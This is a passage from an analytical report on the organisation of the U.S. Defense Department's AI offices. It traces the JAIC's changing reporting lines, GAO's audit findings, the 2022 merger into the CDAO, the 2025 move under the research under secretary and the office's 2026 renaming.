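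Work and Groen both had reasons to welcome the move, since Work's commission had proposed it and Groen's center had gained status from it. Deasy's view is less clear, because neither C4ISRNET nor FedScoop quoted a response from him or his office in their reports on the bill. He left the Pentagon less than three weeks after the bill became law. At the briefing, Groen came close to Deasy's old argument when he said that AI depended on good networks, data services and security.

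Kathleen Hicks, who became Deputy Secretary in February 2021, gave the JAIC useful support that year. In May she issued five "data decrees" on how the department should share and manage its data. In June she began an initiative to send the JAIC's flyaway teams to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, and the memo on access to data followed in September. These orders carried more weight with the services than a request from the JAIC. They may not have depended on the new reporting line, since a Deputy Secretary could have issued the same memos while the center was still under the CIO.

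### GAO's review

GAO reviewed the Pentagon's AI work from September 2020, when the JAIC was still under Deasy, to February 2022, a year after the move. The House Armed Services Committee had requested the review in its report on the same defense bill. In March 2022, GAO published an unclassified version covering the department's strategies, its inventory of AI projects and how well its offices worked together.

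For the first part, GAO compared nine AI strategies and plans with ten characteristics of a good strategy. Two analysts scored each document separately, and a third settled their differences without knowing who had given which score. The documents set goals well but explained poorly what the goals would cost or what might prevent the department from reaching them.

| Characteristic | Fully included | Partly included | Missing |
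|---|---|---|---|
| Outside factors that could affect the goals | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Money and other resources | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Planned steps, with milestones and measures of performance | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Goals | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These faults date from the CIO era, since all the documents appeared between 2018 and 2020. Deasy's office wrote the department's main AI strategy and the plan for governing AI, then passed both to the JAIC. A JAIC official told GAO that resources were still undecided when the strategy came out. The services wrote several of the other documents, but the Deputy Secretary's office shares the blame for those because in September 2018 it ordered the services to write their own AI plans without telling them what to include. A Navy official said that some of the actions in the Navy's plan were proposals that nobody ever carried out.

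The department's inventory of AI projects was an older problem that improved after the move. Congress demanded a proper list in December 2020, and the center delivered one in April 2021, with 685 projects and budget lines. GAO noted that the list left out all classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance budgets, and that the JAIC could not estimate how many projects were missing. The JAIC also could not total the spending, and a higher position in the Pentagon would not have solved that, because AI is usually part of a larger system and has no budget line of its own.

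GAO also surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations with a role in the department's AI work and received 54 replies. Its questions covered June to October 2021, after the JAIC's move. Respondents from 20 organizations said that unclear roles and responsibilities made it harder to work together. An official in the Pentagon's intelligence office said that the services often stayed away from the JAIC's subcommittees, which were still getting organized and tended to discuss basic matters. However, 12 organizations named the Joint Common Foundation among their most important joint activities with the center. Without an earlier survey for comparison, these opinions cannot show whether cooperation improved after the JAIC left the CIO.

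It does show that the department still had no common definition of AI. A steering group had approved one in March 2020, under Deasy, but only 24 percent of respondents used it. Half used a different definition, which Congress had included in another part of the 2021 defense act, the law that raised the JAIC's standing. This second definition added to the confusion that the center was supposed to clear up.

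The confusion over roles also began while the JAIC reported to the CIO, and it continued after the center moved to the Deputy Secretary. The founding memo directed the services to coordinate their larger projects with the JAIC but did not specify who would decide when they disagreed. In late 2021, GAO found that the department still had not identified which organizations had to work with the center or fully defined the center's role in governing AI.

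GAO made seven recommendations, and the department accepted them all. GAO asked for fuller strategies and regular reviews of them, proper plans for the inventory and the Joint Common Foundation, performance indicators, common terms, and clear responsibilities for the services and other offices. It has since closed six, including the one about the Foundation, which it closed after the department stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives. The recommendation on responsibilities was still open in August 2025 because the department had not published the directive meant to define them.

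## The merger into the CDAO and the return to a lower tier

Less than a year after the JAIC began reporting to her office, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks decided to merge it with three other offices. In a memo on 8 December 2021, she created the position of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), effective 1 February 2022. She issued a second memo on the effective date, setting out the new officer's powers. The merged office was also abbreviated CDAO. The Department of Defense disestablished the JAIC in 2022, according to GAO.

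### Four offices in one

| Office | What it did | Whom it had answered to | What Hicks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Spread the use of AI | Deputy Secretary | The CDAO replaced it |
| Defense Digital Service | Fixed software and security problems | Secretary of Defense | It now reported through the CDAO |
| Chief Data Officer's staff | Managed and coordinated data | Deputy Secretary, through the CIO | The staff moved, but their chief still reported through the CIO |
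| Advana | Combined and analyzed the department's data | Comptroller (chief financial officer) | The platform and its team moved |

DefenseScoop also counts the Maven program among the CDAO's predecessors, though neither memo mentions it.

Hicks wanted these offices to stop working separately on parts of the same problem. A senior official told Federal News Network that each had operated "as if the others don't exist", so nobody combined their work or set priorities where it overlapped. An Army unit that wanted to predict truck repairs, for example, might have needed records from Advana, data rules from the Chief Data Officer and software from the JAIC.

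The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence*, written during the merger, supported this reasoning. It cited the company Govini's count of 15 departments and organizations that had funded AI or related technology in fiscal year 2021, often without formal coordination. It also argued that the JAIC had taken on too many jobs, which left it too far from policymaking to lead on policy and too short of technical staff to lead on algorithms. But it warned that if later Pentagon leaders cared less about AI, there would be no separate AI center to keep their attention on it.

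The Defense Digital Service lost its direct reporting line to the Secretary's office in the merger. Its leaders had long believed that this line helped them work quickly. Hicks put a supervisor in between, which plainly added a management layer for that team, although the official who briefed reporters denied that the CDAO was a new layer.

### What the CDAO gained

Congress had moved the JAIC's director closer to the Deputy Secretary without making him a Principal Staff Assistant. Hicks gave the CDAO that status, and with it several powers that the JAIC had lacked:

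- to write department-wide policy on data and AI, including policy that assigned tasks to other offices and the services
- to use the Secretary's own legal authority within that area, except where a law or executive order prevented it
- to represent the office on the bodies that govern the department
- to request waivers from Pentagon rules that obstructed digital projects, with a deadline for the reply

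The CDAO also took over the JAIC's limited authority to sign contracts, special hiring powers and a legal right to access the department's data.

For the hypothetical Navy project that duplicated an Army one, the CDAO could therefore write a policy requiring the two services to share their tools, whereas the JAIC could only recommend sharing. But Hicks gave the CDAO control over only the merged offices' money and staff, so if the Navy went ahead with its $20 million project anyway, the CDAO still had to ask the Deputy Secretary to stop it.

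A third memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided responsibility for AI between the CDAO and the USD(R&E). The USD(R&E) would lead on policy from basic research up to developmental prototypes, and the CDAO would lead on adoption from the point where troops could try a prototype in operations. This kept the separation the Pentagon had chosen in 2018.

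### The CIO's remaining role

Hicks chose John Sherman, the sitting CIO, as acting CDAO. This put one person in charge of both the CIO's office and the JAIC again, thirteen months after Congress had taken the JAIC away from the CIO. The CIO's office did not formally regain control of AI, because Sherman held the two posts separately and reported directly to Hicks as acting CDAO.

The division of work partly reflected Deasy's argument that AI depends on infrastructure. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks. The CDAO would help decide what that infrastructure had to do and set policy for the data and AI that ran on it. The NSCAI had recommended a similar separation in 2020, but the new arrangement added a formal way for the AI office to state its needs.

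The Chief Data Officer was the exception, because the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 required him to report through the CIO and Hicks could not override it. She moved his staff to the CDAO and told him to work with it, while he continued to report to the CIO. This mattered little while Sherman held both the CIO and CDAO jobs, but his successor as CDAO would be in charge of a data staff whose chief reported to the CIO. Hicks told the CDAO to draft a change in the law.

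Section 232 moved the JAIC out of the CIO's office on 1 January 2021, before the merger. In the merger, Hicks took only the data staff from the CIO. Some accounts wrongly date AI's departure to the merger. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the 2021 memo as moving the reporting line from the CIO to the Deputy Secretary. The official who briefed reporters that December implied the same by saying that companies commonly had data, analytics and AI "pulled out of the CIO's office". In judging the CIO-era model, the gains from merging AI with data should therefore not be counted as gains from leaving the CIO.

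### Results under the Deputy Secretary

Hicks set 1 June 2022 as the target for full operation, and the office became fully operational that year. In April 2022, the Department of Defense had named Craig Martell, a machine-learning specialist from industry, as the office's first permanent head (*DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*). Radha Plumb succeeded him in 2024 and Douglas Matty took over in 2025, giving the CDAO three permanent heads in about three years.

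DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* credits the CDAO with an online marketplace for buying technology, the department's 2023 data and AI strategy, and a first usable version of the system for connecting the services and allies in battle. Mulchandani had made an earlier form of that system the JAIC's priority in 2020. The article also describes an internal review, revealed in May 2023, which showed that some staff were deeply dissatisfied with how senior leaders ran the office.

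Auditors found weaknesses that the higher position had not fixed. GAO reported that the CDAO had not properly defined and identified the department's AI workforce, much the same gap that RAND had described in 2019. The DoD Office of Inspector General evaluated the office in 2024. The CDAO's acting policy chief neither accepted nor rejected its recommendations, but supplied a plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy, which settled one of them. The Inspector General also wanted the CDAO to review the department's existing AI guidance, which was still being revised, and approve a current policy. The CDAO had had the authority to write policy since February 2022, so a lack of rank does not explain the delay.

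Its work on testing and responsible AI followed a similar course. Hicks made the CDAO the lead on "AI assurance" (checking that systems work as intended), in collaboration with the research chief and the department's operational testers. A CDAO division later built tools for testing and monitoring AI, including a method for evaluating large language models. In 2022 the department published a plan with 64 lines of effort for putting its ethical principles into practice. Under the plan, the CDAO would write the guidance, and the services and agencies would do most of the work.

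GAO reviewed the plan in October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. The council that was supposed to resolve problems among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI.

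Almost all of that gap occurred while the CDAO still reported to the Deputy Secretary. The staffing figures date from after the office moved to a lower tier, but without earlier figures, they do not show that the move caused the shortage. GAO asked the CDAO to address its staffing needs and to define the council's duties and how often it should meet. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

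### The move under research and engineering

On 14 August 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary under the second Trump administration, placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the USD(R&E). The CDAO had already lost many senior leaders and technical staff that year, so some of its difficulties predated the move. It now reported to an official below the Deputy Secretary, as the JAIC had under Deasy, so the change is a partial test of how much reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary matters.

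Feinberg said he wanted to put one official in charge of AI strategy, development and use, tie research more closely to deployment, give the main AI platforms a settled owner and budget, and simplify management. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and up to 120 days to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter and what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the adoption of commercial AI, as the White House's AI Action Plan required.

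Two of these aims addressed real problems. Tarraf and colleagues had criticized the JAIC's uncertain funding, and Shanahan had encountered the gap between research and use at Project Maven. The case for moving the CDAO's work on adoption was weaker. Both the 2018 and the 2022 arrangements had kept adoption separate from research, and an office that mostly buys mature commercial products needs a laboratory less than one that develops its own.

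Shanahan objected mainly to the message the move sent. He told Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, that when an office loses its direct line to the top, people in the military hear "This isn't a priority," whatever the intention. He thought the change would have made more sense if the services had been further along in adopting AI. He also noted that the memo did not mention the CDAO's work with the combatant commands, which had tested and used its early command-and-control software.

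Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, agreed that the move was risky, but said its success would depend on whether the services now had enough momentum to manage without a powerful central office. Another former official, speaking anonymously, saw a possible advantage if AI was becoming an ordinary part of the department's business, as it was in industry, but worried that a research office was the wrong place to lead wide and fast deployment. A defense official responded to the critics by saying the realignment would add no layers of review.

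The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion" and compared the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. That unit had also once reported to the USD(R&E), and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". In the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, Congress made the unit's director report to the Secretary "without intervening authority", the phrase it had used for the JAIC three years earlier. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider the same requirement for the CDAO.

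This comparison is useful because it involves the same under secretary and a similar job, but it rests on officials' opinions and is not direct evidence about the CIO. Later events also showed that a legal reporting line may do little to protect an office. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put both the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office, the NSCAI's example in 2020, under Michael's "overall supervision". The law still entitled the first to report to the Secretary and the second to the Deputy Secretary. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* judged that neither Hegseth nor his deputy was likely to welcome an attempt to go around Michael.

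### The record since August 2025

Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, as CDAO that month. Hegseth's AI strategy gave the office seven "pace-setting projects". One was GenAI.mil, which had opened in December 2025 and offers commercial language models to the department's personnel. The other six covered new ways of fighting with AI, AI agents for planning and command, simulation, faster use of intelligence in weapons, deterrence, and AI agents for office work.

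Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and allowed the CDAO to work faster. His clearest example was that the office no longer had to run its own business department and could concentrate on delivering software. He also said that Michael's decision to name applied AI as one of six critical technologies had sent a stronger signal than the old arrangement. This directly answered Shanahan, although Mapes was unlikely to criticize the office he now worked for.

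Some evidence supports his view. Michael said that GenAI.mil had grown from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The CDAO launched its project on AI agents with the Indo-Pacific Command, so its work with at least one combatant command continued. In September 2026 the War Data Platform, which grew out of Advana, received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, Newsroom America reported. Hicks had told the CDAO in 2022 to make sure Advana passed its audits.

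None of this isolates the effect of the reporting line. GenAI.mil used a model Google had already built, and a similar product would have been much harder to offer in 2020. The project also had the Secretary's personal backing. Usage figures show that people opened the tool, but not whether it improved their work. The record is evidence against the prediction that AI would lose leaders' attention once the CDAO moved down a tier.

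A rule on data may have mattered more than the CDAO's place on the organization chart. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that any office refusing the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael would then resolve the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary. The JAIC had no such procedure under Deasy. The rule covers only data, so it would not stop the Navy, for instance, from spending money on a duplicate project.

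Shanahan liked the reasons for bringing the innovation offices together but predicted friction, because the division between Michael's office and the CDAO was now unclear. Groen agreed and looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

### Congress and the new name

Congress has so far left the CDAO where Feinberg put it, without a direct line to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists new duties for the department on AI security and testing, but no change to the CDAO's reporting line. The act did require a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Deputy Secretary and the military's second-ranking officer would lead it jointly and that the CDAO would be a member. The NSCAI had asked for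 a similar committee six years earlier, with power to redirect programs and money. The new committee's listed tasks are to shape strategy, analyze the technology and identify the resources needed.

In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed adding the CDAO's title to section 238, the 2018 provision on AI, and giving the office a long list of duties on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human experts across many fields. The amendment did not specify whom the CDAO should report to, but it would have required the Secretary to report on any deficiencies in the office's structure, staffing and coordination.

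The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed raising the CIO's rank in its bill for fiscal year 2027, which would create an Under Secretary for Cyber, Information, and Networks who would also be the CIO. The CIO, to whom the JAIC reported under Deasy, would then have the same rank as the official who now supervises the CDAO. The CIO also still makes some of the rules for AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the current CIO, approved procedures that took effect on 8 September 2026.

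On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the announcement, published in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. The office remained under Michael.

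It is now harder to tell who runs the office's programs. Before the change, the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people, including the directors of Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the new website named only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon would not say who had replaced her.
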